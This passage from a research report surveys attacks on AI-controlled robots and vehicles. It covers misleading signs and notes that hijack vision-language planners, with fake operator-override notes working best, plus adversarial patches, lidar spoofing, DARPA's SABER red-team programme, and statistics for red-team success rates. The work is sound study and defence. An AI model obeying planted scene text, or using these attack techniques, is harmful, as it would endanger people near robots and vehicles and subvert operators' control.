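| Landing, InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| CloudTrack, InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |

These are model-level success rates on still pictures, which came from simulators for the drones and from real streets for DriveLM. The signs for GPT-4o worked almost as well on new pictures as on the old ones. The result for InternVL is weaker. On the new driving pictures, it made the attacker's choice 33.1 per cent of the time with no sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

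The often-quoted 95.5 per cent for CloudTrack comes from the first version of *CHAI* (2025). The revised paper repeats that figure in its introduction, but its results table lists 92.0 per cent. SceneTAP's score on CloudTrack with InternVL also fell between versions, from 82.5 to 42.5 per cent, widening CHAI's lead from ten points to fifty. CHAI leads by a wide margin on the landing task in both versions.

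SceneTAP was also built for a different purpose, which was to produce text that blends into a scene. Cao and colleagues tested it mainly on questions about pictures. On LingoQA, a set of driving questions, the attack raised GPT-4o's error rate from 47.1 to 73.4 per cent. Their physical evidence consists of four example scenes.

Burbano and colleagues imitated SceneTAP's approach by optimising a separate CHAI sign for each landing picture. The success rate rose to 84.4 per cent on those pictures but fell to 48.4 per cent on new ones, compared with 71.4 per cent for the shared sign.

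The choice of words mattered more than the colours in most tests. In the landing tests with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time, CHAI's phrases in plain colours 25.5 per cent, and the full method 72.8 per cent. The 25.5 per cent figure seems to cover every phrase on the list, so part of the rise to 72.8 per cent may come from picking the best phrase rather than from the colours.

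The team also tried an ordinary pixel patch on the landing task, with another model, LLaVA. The patch worked 10 per cent of the time when it covered 5.5 per cent of the picture, and 40 per cent of the time when it covered 64 per cent. Fernandez and colleagues did far better with patches on three other driving systems, so these results don't show that patches are useless against such systems.

There is limited evidence that CHAI transfers to other languages and models. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English each worked on DriveLM, but there was only one example of each. In the paper, "transfer" means that a sign also works on new pictures. The researchers ran a separate search for each model and did not report testing signs found for GPT-4o on InternVL, or the reverse.

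### From still pictures to a moving robot

One CHAI experiment tracked a drone's decisions through to landing in the flight simulator AirSim. The drone chose the safe roof in every run without a sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92 per cent of runs when that roof carried a sign. The attack succeeded at the system level, though only in simulation and on a single flight path that the team replayed.

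The researchers ran the physical test with a robot car based on the Berkeley Autonomous Race Car project. They parked a second robot in front of it, so that the right command was "stop", and put a printed sign either on that robot or beside it. GPT-4o output a command to proceed in 87.8 per cent of cases with the sign on the second robot and 92.5 per cent with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3 per cent without a sign. The figures for InternVL were 54.3 and 42.1 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent without a sign. One of GPT-4o's explanations contained a warning that the car might hit something if it moved forward, followed by the sign as a reason to go.

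The printing, camera and lighting were real, which makes this much better evidence than a test with signs pasted into images. But the team calculated the rates from the model's answers to photographs taken in various positions and lighting conditions, so the "at least 87 per cent" counts the model's commands rather than actual collisions. It also applies only to GPT-4o. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs, so the test does not separate the effect of the message from that of an unfamiliar object.

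None of these results gives a success rate for a commercial vehicle. DriveLM is a research system, and here it ran on general-purpose models that were not specially trained for driving. A production car may have separate obstacle detection and emergency braking that written signs cannot override. The evidence supports little more than the cautious statement in UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) that self-driving cars "may be vulnerable". GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may respond to signs differently.

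### What the attacker needs to know

Burbano and colleagues argue that system prompts often appear in product documentation or leak. This is plausible for a robot sold in large numbers, since every unit may use the same prompt. The request for a particular task is harder to discover. In the CloudTrack example, CHAI copied the police force's name from the search request onto the decoy car. An attacker who hadn't seen the request would have had to guess the name. The attacker must also know which model the robot uses and be able to query it.

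The researchers did not run CHAI without the system prompt, so their results do not show how much the prompt helped. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, a 2026 paper, argues that real attackers often cannot see a user's request, which may be a private voice command, and proposes an attack that does not require seeing it.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful numbers on this question in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They wrote 20 notes in advance, without optimising them, and photographed each one on a table under a robot arm. The model's task was to choose a fruit and put it in the blue basket. They tried three versions of the command, three table layouts and three models, and repeated each combination ten times.

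The notes produced the attacker's choice in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never produced it, so the content of the notes caused the failures. Each model's 1,800 attack trials covered only 180 combinations of picture and command, and the arm never moved.

Notes that claimed to come from an operator, a safety rule or the system itself succeeded in 57 to 80 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini under all three versions of the command. Notes that replaced the sorting rule worked only when the command spelled out a rule, and then in 20 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and 38 per cent with Gemini. An attacker who knows the command can therefore choose from more kinds of note, but a false claim of authority works well without that knowledge. The attacker still needs to know roughly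 what the robot is doing, because the notes that claimed authority referred to its baskets.

The same experiment tests whether the same note works on different models, which CHAI does not. On average across the three models, a note announcing an operator's override succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, and a note forbidding the correct basket succeeded in 67 per cent. Other notes were far less reliable, including one that worked every time on Gemini under two of the commands but never on the other two models.

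The researchers explain the differences between models with a simple product:

attack success rate = share of trials in which the model mentions the note × share of those in which it complies.

GPT-4o mentioned the notes 35.1% of the time and obeyed 76.7% of those it mentioned, so it both mentioned and obeyed about 27% of them. Gemini mentioned the notes more often (52.1%) but obeyed a smaller share of those (56.4%), for a combined rate of 29%. Qwen did less of both (24.2% and 20.7%), for a combined rate of 5%.

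In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about the attacker's chances. They added small, plain text to a corner of each picture and gave seven models a user request that conflicted with it. Most of the models could read the text but rarely acted on it, and GPT-5 often left it out of its plans. However, the text was much less prominent than a CHAI sign, and CHAI's rooftop attack worked on Qwen when the researchers repeated it.

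### Defences that leave the robot able to read

Burbano and colleagues discuss several defences but do not test them. A robot could accept instructions only from authenticated people, which might suit a household but not a public street. Engineers could filter out text or train models to resist misleading signs. They might also adapt existing defences that come with a mathematical guarantee against patches of limited size.

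Samarakoon and colleagues measured three simple defences against their notes. The table gives the attack success rate per trial.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ask the model to check its plan in a separate call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Cover all text before the model sees the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

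Covering the text appears to work perfectly because the sorting task required no reading. It would also stop a warehouse robot from reading shelf labels and the company's delivery robot from noticing that a lane was closed. The notes were also fixed in advance, and the researchers leave optimised ones for later work.

Chang and colleagues measured this drawback on an image-editing agent. A filter that removed every embedded instruction blocked the useful ones, such as copyright warnings, along with the misleading ones. They propose splitting the work into three calls to the model. The first lists all the text in the picture, the second decides whether each message is a legitimate constraint or an attempt to take over the agent, and the third makes the plan. With GPT-4o, misleading text then succeeded in less than 6 per cent of cases, and the agent followed 81 to 100 per cent of the useful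 messages. Three calls take longer than one, which could be a serious problem for a moving car.

They also tried the system on a real robot arm. Without the system, GPT-4o ignored a handwritten wet-paint warning and planned to move the toy, and it refused a legitimate job because of words in a nearby artwork. The arm's software handled both situations correctly when the system was added. These are single demonstrations, too few to support the paper's claim that its results "reliably transfer to physical deployments".

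### Labels that rename an object

Text can also mislead a robot about what an object is. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed printed labels around simulated homes, each naming the object that a household robot was looking for. If a label appeared beside something else, the robot could mistake it for the target, store the error in its map of the room, and later pick up and deliver the wrong object. The error stayed in the map after the label left the camera's view, much as three of the four production cars stored signs.

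The attack succeeded in 67.8 per cent of 59 episodes. Because the robot often failed without any attack, Iranmanesh and Liu selected these from a set of 1,199, keeping only those in which they could attribute a failure to the label. The robot's original detector does not respond to written text, so they added CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with words, and allowed it to overrule the detector. The result shows how far a reading error can spread through a robot's software, but not how many household robots would make that error.

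### Robots that skip the written decision

A vision-language-action model turns a picture and an instruction directly into a robot's movements, without a separate planner that writes "stop" or "continue". These models seem less likely to obey signs, because two of them rarely responded even to a change in their typed instructions. In *Heed*, a November 2026 study, researchers switched the instruction to another task that was possible in the same scene. GR00T N1.7 completed the new task in only 96 of 2,160 episodes, and in 44 of those it finished the old task first. π0.5 completed the new task in 18 of 2,160.

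Pixel patches are a more serious threat to such robots. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, a June 2026 paper, describes trials with a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, an open model. The team mounted an 18-centimetre square print in the workspace, facing the camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, with 50 trials in each condition. These results are stronger evidence than commands scored from photographs because they record failures of the whole system on a physical robot. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a physical attack that works on several model designs and on real robots.

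A patch can steer a robot as well as spoil its task. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers brought a printed patch into view while a robot arm was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when they took the patch away and returned to the chosen position when they put it back.

The same study tested OpenVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The black-box attack succeeded 79.3 or 86.0 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers applied the patch. But the reported attack success rate was 23.5 per cent with no patch and 39.5 per cent with an ordinary one, so the measure probably counts any failed task. An unfamiliar picture on the table also causes some failures by itself.

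## DARPA's SABER programme for military ground and air vehicles

A vehicle moving over rough ground in changing light is harder to attack than a robot arm beside a printed square. On 29 January 2025, the US military research agency DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to test attacks on military AI in field conditions (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). SABER funds a red team to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones. It will focus on systems the military could deploy within one to three years, according to DARPA's *SABER* page.

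DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which invited companies to bid, states that researchers who attack models usually control the model's exact input and often have its weights. They rarely ask how an attacker would obtain the weights or get the altered input to the model. Their results give an upper bound on what an attack can do, and DARPA calls it an open question whether real attacks would reach that bound. The Department of Defense has established procedures for testing cybersecurity under realistic conditions, but nothing comparable for AI components.

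In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, says that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks. The programme covers models that interpret data, such as object detectors, but not generative models such as chatbots.

### Who builds the tools and who uses them

The solicitation divides the work among four groups:

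| Group | Job |
|---|---|
| Technique developers (several contracts) | Survey, choose and build ways to attack AI components |
| Integrator (one contract) | Combine these techniques into a single toolkit |
| Government team | Plan the exercises, carry out the attacks and measure their effect |
| Blue teams | Provide their existing vehicles and support the tests |

The developers, the integrator and the government team form the red team. Developers attend the exercises, but the government team carries out the attacks, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This division of work should show whether a tool works for someone other than its inventor, which few academic studies test. One weakness is that the government team evaluates exercises that measure its own performance.

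Bastian (2025) says in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for bidders, that no adequate tools exist for this kind of red team. Counterfit and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox cannot place an object in front of a vehicle or interfere with its sensors, and Arsenal's profiles for Caldera operate only within a computer network. Bastian eventually wants a software agent that reads a description of a military system and recommends which techniques to try on it.

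### Two exercises and one score

Each of the two exercises lasts nine months and includes week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The government team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to establish a baseline, and adds the newly built tools in the other three.

In the ground exercise, vehicles navigate autonomously across terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce their average speed. In the air exercise, the red team tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Average speed and mission failure are both system-level measures that require no judge model. They also avoid simulator errors, although weather and terrain will vary between runs.

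DARPA says it will not supply passwords, model weights or backdoored sensors before an attack. It also plans to compare white-box, gray-box (partial knowledge), black-box and "hidden-box" access, which one bidder called "no box". DARPA does not explain in the documents how white-box testing is possible if it withholds the weights, though the red team may have to steal them first. The comparison could be one of SABER's most useful results because it would show how much an attack depends on what the attacker knows.

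DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C).

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in a given exercise. The goal is to beat the baseline by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

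Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 16 km/h under attack, so that P is 0.8. Let T and C also be 0.8, and let the weights be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The baseline score is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the final target is 1.75. The team could reach the target by slowing the vehicle to about 7 km/h with time and cost unchanged, or by leaving the speed at 16 km/h and cutting T and C to 0.34 each.

Under this formula, an attack that did nothing, took no time and cost nothing would score 1/0.5 = 2 in this example, which is better than the target. DARPA can reduce the problem by giving more weight to P, and it says it designed the formula to show trade-offs between solutions. But a reported improvement of 40 per cent would mean little without the separate values of P, T and C.

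For drones, Bastian's slides define P as the mission failure rate divided by the normal success rate, so a more damaging attack would raise P and lower the score. The solicitation's definition avoids this problem by using the same measure with and without an attack.

### Combining physical, cyber and electronic attacks

SABER groups its techniques under the acronym PACE, which stands for physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare. Electronic warfare here means using directed energy, such as radio waves or light, to interfere with sensors.

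Bastian's slides mark eight points where a red team could attack a drone that detects targets. The red team could alter the scene while the blue team collects training data, interfere with a sensor, or corrupt the link between the sensor and the database. It could also break into the database, tamper with the model, degrade the data that reaches the running model, probe the model for information, or place a patch in the drone's view. Most published attacks on cameras and classifiers use only one or two of these points.

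Different kinds of technique can make each other more effective. DARPA's examples include a cyberattack that copies a model's weights to improve other attacks, and a glare-resistant printing material that makes patches more reliable outdoors. A team with both could compute a patch on the real model, instead of relying on transfer from a surrogate as the traffic-sign attacks did, and print it in a form more likely to work in sunlight. However, the combined attack fails if any step fails. If a break-in, a patch and its placement each succeed 70 per cent of the time, independently, all three succeed about 34 per cent of the time.

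DARPA also describes an attacker who gains access to stored training data and changes it so that the model performs poorly in one kind of environment but well on test ranges. An ordinary acceptance test would miss this. DARPA promises to test poisoned data pipelines but does not guarantee that a blue team will train on the poisoned data.

An attack counts in SABER only if it works through an AI component. Changing a model's weights to alter a vehicle's steering is in scope, but taking over the steering directly is not. This rule keeps SABER from repeating ordinary cybersecurity tests, but it may be hard to apply. A vehicle might stop because jamming made its perception model miss the path, or because ordinary software noticed a faulty sensor. Its average speed would fall in both cases, so the team will need recorded data to find the cause.

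### Lidar spoofing as a tool made of hardware

Electronic attacks need equipment as well as software. Lidar spoofing, which uses a laser to send false signals to a vehicle's lidar, is the best-documented example relevant to SABER's ground vehicles, although the public documents do not say that SABER will use it.

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If c is the speed of light and t the time until the echo returns, the distance is

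d = c × t / 2.

An echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) indicates an object 30 metres away. A basic lidar cannot distinguish its own echo from other light of the same wavelength that arrives while its receiver is active. Attackers can use this to make the lidar detect an object that is not there or miss a real one.

Injection requires precise timing, because a false pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds late puts the point 1.5 metres too far away. To produce a convincing shape, the attacker has to know the lidar's scan pattern and where the lidar is in that pattern at each moment. *You Can't See Me* (2022) identifies this synchronisation and aiming the laser as the two main difficulties with a moving vehicle.

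Newer sensors make synchronisation much harder. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* tested nine popular lidars, whereas earlier research had focused on one older model, the VLP-16. Key assumptions behind the earlier attacks failed on the eight newer models. Many recent lidars fire at randomly varied times, so an attacker cannot predict the next pulse. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which checks the spacing between pulses to recognise the lidar's own echoes. Manufacturers added both features mainly to stop lidars from interfering with each other.

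In high-frequency removal, the attacker sends pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar, without needing to synchronise with it, and the real echoes disappear among them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise. Fingerprinting greatly weakens this attack, because a false pulse can match the expected spacing only by chance.

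*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the spoofing attack for lidars with fingerprinting. It uses partial knowledge of the scan timing to send pulses at a much higher rate without overheating the laser. On three commercial lidars, it removed more than 96 per cent of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

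Sato and colleagues also improved the aiming. Earlier physical tests had not gone beyond vehicle speeds of 5 km/h or distances of 15 metres. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres. They tracked the lidar with an infrared camera and attacked a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. The ordinary high-frequency attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. The rig had to stay on target for the 5.4 seconds the car took to cover those 90 metres. The version for fingerprinted lidars succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away, which would leave room to brake if the attack then weakened.

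In a separate test, a vehicle controlled by Autoware failed to detect a mock car and drove into it. This is strong evidence because the whole system failed, but Sato and colleagues ran the removal test at 5 km/h, at night, on a closed private road. Nobody has publicly shown the same crash at 60 km/h. The roadside attack also assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. A military vehicle crossing rough ground would pitch and turn, and the rig would have to track it. SABER's exercises could test whether the rig can do this.

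Spoofing can also corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused errors of more than 4.2 metres, greater than the width of a typical traffic lane, in three popular localisation programs. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extends the attack to more kinds of surroundings, but it requires knowledge of the lidar's scan pattern and may work less well on newer lidars.

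Some researchers have looked for ways to avoid the aiming problem. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigates electromagnetic interference instead of laser light. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that laser spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles, and studies malware hidden in the lidar and activated by an outside signal. That attack combines cyber and electronic techniques, much as SABER proposes to do.

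### Attacking several sensors at once

One bidder asked whether the red team could attack a single sensor or had to defeat them all. The bidder listed colour cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. DARPA replied that the team "will need to consider effects on multiple sensors" but did not confirm the list. According to the solicitation, the ground vehicles will probably also have thermal cameras, GPS and radar.

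The bidder's question referred to RACER, a DARPA programme for fast off-road vehicles. DARPA held RACER's eighth and final experiment at Fort Irwin in California.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two, which is called sensor fusion. Suppose an attack fools the camera 50 per cent of the time and the lidar 96 per cent of the time, independently. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker must hide the obstacle from both, which works 48 per cent of the time. But the same rule makes it easier to stop the vehicle with a false obstacle, because fooling one sensor is enough, and at least one attack works 98 per cent of the time. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, hiding a real one works 98 per cent of the time and faking one works 48 per cent of the time.

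In the ground exercise, the red team wants to slow the vehicle. A vehicle that brakes for anything suspicious might be safer from collisions but easier to delay. Against a drone on a strike mission, the team might instead want to hide the target from both of the drone's cameras.

If the fusion software requires camera and lidar data to agree, the false data must match across both. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) got past the fusion software by inserting an object into camera images and a corresponding cluster of points into lidar data at the same location. The researchers edited recorded data rather than attacking physical sensors, and left a physics-based simulation for later work. A real attack would have to produce both false signals at the right moment while the vehicle was moving.

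*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests of eight simulated attacks on cameras and three on radar. Each attack altered only the camera images or only the radar data. Such tests can show how much the unaffected sensor compensates, but not whether a team could defeat both sensors together. Published work therefore offers little guidance on the problem DARPA has set its red team.

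### Contracts but no public results

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025 but awarded the first contracts later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports awards of $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million to BAE Systems. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Kitware is developing physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems, and will take part in field tests. These announcements do not identify the company that will integrate the toolkit.

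HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists 51 bids and gives the dates of Lockheed Martin's contract as 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, which matches SABER's planned 24 months. If the programme began on 1 February 2026 and kept to its schedule, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027. Three of its four experiments would have taken place by the end of November 2026, and the drone exercise would start in March 2027. DARPA has not confirmed these dates.

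As of early December 2026, no results from either exercise are public, including any baseline, effectiveness score or account of a combined attack on a military vehicle. Everything known about the exercises comes from plans and contract announcements, so SABER has not yet publicly closed the gap it was set up to address.

### Realistic tests that outsiders cannot check

Unlike university researchers, SABER's red team gets access to real military vehicles, has months to improve its tools, and can test the same attack with different amounts of information. SABER also covers the system that collects data and retrains the model. Bastian considers this essential, and told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work was "overly focused on the model".

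The drawback of SABER's exercises is their secrecy. Participants need at least a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. The secrecy is reasonable because a reliable way to stop an American vehicle would be valuable to an enemy, and engineers may need months or years to fix the weakness. Some of the research can probably be done outside classified settings, but DARPA has not promised to release any of it.

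Secrecy also limits who can fix the weaknesses. SABER does not fund defences, although the red team will share its findings with the blue teams. Published lidar attacks, by contrast, have prompted other researchers to work on defences. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that varies its pulses unpredictably from shot to shot so that it can recognise its own echoes. Carmakers also use cameras and lidars, and could learn from SABER's tests if they were allowed to see them.

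Other government offices may be able to check the work, since DARPA's intended users include the Pentagon's office for operational testing and US Cyber Command. For everyone else, DARPA could publish the number of runs, the level of access and the separate values of P, T and C without explaining how to carry out an attack. These figures might still show which vehicles are easy to stop, so DARPA would probably have to combine results from several systems or wait until the blue teams had fixed the problems.

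## Counting, rating and reporting what the tools find

A test of an AI component usually produces a count, such as 15 successful attacks in 200 attempts, whereas a conventional penetration tester can show the owner a stolen file. The component's owner has to decide how serious that result is, and someone has to report it to whoever can fix it.

### Three rates from one test

In a hypothetical test, the haulage company attacks a copy of its payment agent that holds dummy money. The testers write ten scenarios, each with a different goal for the attacker, and make 20 attempts at each. They succeed in 12 of the 20 attempts at one scenario, three at another, and none at the other eight.

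The attack success rate per attempt is 15/200, or 7.5 per cent. The rate per scenario is 2/10, or 20 per cent, if one success in 20 attempts is enough to break a scenario. A real attacker might have a smaller budget, such as five emails before the company blocks the sender. If k of the M recorded attempts at a scenario worked, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

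1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five attempts, the chance is 99.6 per cent for the attack that worked 12 times, 60.1 per cent for the one that worked three times and zero for the rest, an average of 16 per cent. All three rates are correct, so a report has to state which one it gives and how many attempts the attacker had.

### What a run of failures proves

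An attack that never worked in a test may still work sometimes. If its true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, a one-sided 95 per cent bound, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
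| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5,990 | 0.05% |

Most of the altered traffic signs failed as attacks in all three of their runs on a production car. Judging from those three runs alone, the true success rate of any one of these signs could still be as high as 63 per cent.

Low rates can also mislead when the attacker can keep trying. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

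1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.39,

or 39 per cent. A program could send 1,000 messages to a chatbot in an afternoon, but nobody could hang 1,000 different posters in front of a camera in that time.

### Why attempts are often not independent

In the payment test, 20 attempts at each scenario broke 20 per cent of the scenarios, because all the successes came from two scenarios. A tester who knew only the success rate of 7.5 per cent per attempt might expect them to break 79 per cent (1 − 0.925²⁰).

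CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a similar gap in real data. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using five injection tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the second figure would have been almost 100 per cent. Some tasks were much harder than others, and repetition helps little with a task that the agent almost never carries out.

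Repeated attempts may also share conditions, so three drives past the same print in the same sunshine could all fail for one reason. In the extreme case, they count as a single trial, and the upper limit rises from 63 to 95 per cent.

A hundred attempts on a language model can be near copies of one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an attack that sent one fixed text per goal 100 times to a model with its deliberate randomness switched off. The attempts differed only because of small irregularities in how the server batched requests. To check for this, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. A result close to 1 shows that the replies vary, though differently worded refusals would also count as distinct.

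When rates vary between goals, a tester needs a model of that variation to predict what a larger budget would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If S is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n attempts, the predicted share for a larger budget of N attempts is

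1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α.

The tester estimates α from the small test. A low α means many requests almost never work, so extra attempts add little. If 60 per cent of requests succeed within 100 attempts, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84 per cent with an α of 0.4 but only 68 per cent with an α of 0.1. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict results for 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fitted α applies only to the requests, attack, target and judge in the test.

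Which attack works better can also depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a trained attacker on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

### When two success rates can be compared

A buyer choosing between two models, or a red team choosing between two tools, needs rates that can be compared. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for this: the rates must estimate comparable quantities, and the test must measure those quantities accurately.

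They show how a published comparison broke the first condition. Its creators reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89 per cent for their own attack and 31 per cent for an older one, GCG. The new attack collected 392 replies to each request and a scoring model picked the most promising, while GCG got one reply. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

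Plain repetition is a necessary baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the temperature (the setting for randomness) raised to 2.0. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88 per cent on the same model with a similar budget, and many of the others scored below 60 per cent. The figures are not exactly comparable because the judges differed. Still, if a tool cannot beat repetition, its results are not evidence that its technique adds anything.

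Some of those requests were barely harmful. The set included ten meant to violate AI companies' rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine is not necessarily unsafe.

Judge errors can distort a comparison even if the same judge scores both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system, so the reported rates are 46 and 60 per cent.

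*AVISE* reports a real case of this. AVISE is an open-source testing tool from the University of Oulu. Its developers ran 25 jailbreak conversations against nine open models, first with a language model that adapted the later messages to the target's replies and then with fixed messages. They also read all the conversations themselves.

| Version of the attack | Successes according to the judge | Successes according to the researchers |
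|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | 60 of 225 (27%) | 19 of 225 (8%) |
| Adapted messages | 113 of 225 (50%) | 108 of 225 (48%) |

Adapting the messages roughly doubled the success rate by the judge's count and raised it almost sixfold by the researchers' count. The counts differed because the fixed conversations often drifted off the subject, and the judge wrongly scored many of the resulting replies as successes.

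A judge may also give inconsistent verdicts. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four attacks on five models and counted a success only if the judge returned the same harmful verdict ten times in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, but the test used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a rate by ten points.

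Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single-verdict rates are inflated, but the stricter rate can be too low. A judge that recognises a real success 95 per cent of the time, independently on each call, would return ten correct verdicts in a row only 60 per cent of the time. A judge at temperature zero may repeat the same mistake on every call. Checking a sample by hand, as AVISE's developers did, is a better way to find out how reliable a judge is.

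Defences tested only against fixed attacks can look stronger than they are. In CAISI's tests, new attacks written for the model raised the attackers' success rate from 11 to 81 per cent.

### How AVISE handles repeated runs

AVISE lets users choose how many times to run a test and reports a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. It uses the Wilson formula, which works better than the simplest methods for small samples. If p is the observed rate, n the number of results and z = 1.96, the interval is

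(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The adapted attack succeeded in 10 of 25 scenarios on Mistral 3.2 24B, a rate of 40 per cent with an interval from 23 to 59 per cent. With 100 runs at the same rate, the interval would be 31 to 50 per cent. AVISE displays a warning when a test has fewer than 100 runs. Its published example carries that warning because the developers ran each scenario only once per configuration.

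These samples are too small to rank the strongest models. The judge counted two successes against Qwen 3.5 35B and three against Nemotron 3 Super 120B, but the researchers' own reading found three against Qwen and two against Nemotron.

Running the same 25 scenarios four times would produce 100 results and a narrower interval, but the formula assumes independent cases, and repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. The developers picked the scenarios by hand, and all 25 concern six illegal activities, so the interval is a poor guide to other kinds of request.

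### What a reproducible report records

*AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange of the software-security non-profit OWASP, recommends that testers report the steps that reproduce a finding and the rate at which it recurred, instead of a single pass or fail. It also recommends that they test the versions, prompts, tools and permissions that the live product uses, list the areas they did not test and repeat the test after a fix.

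For the payment agent, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | What the report records |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release and the date of the test |
| Settings | Temperature, system prompt, tools, permissions and filters |
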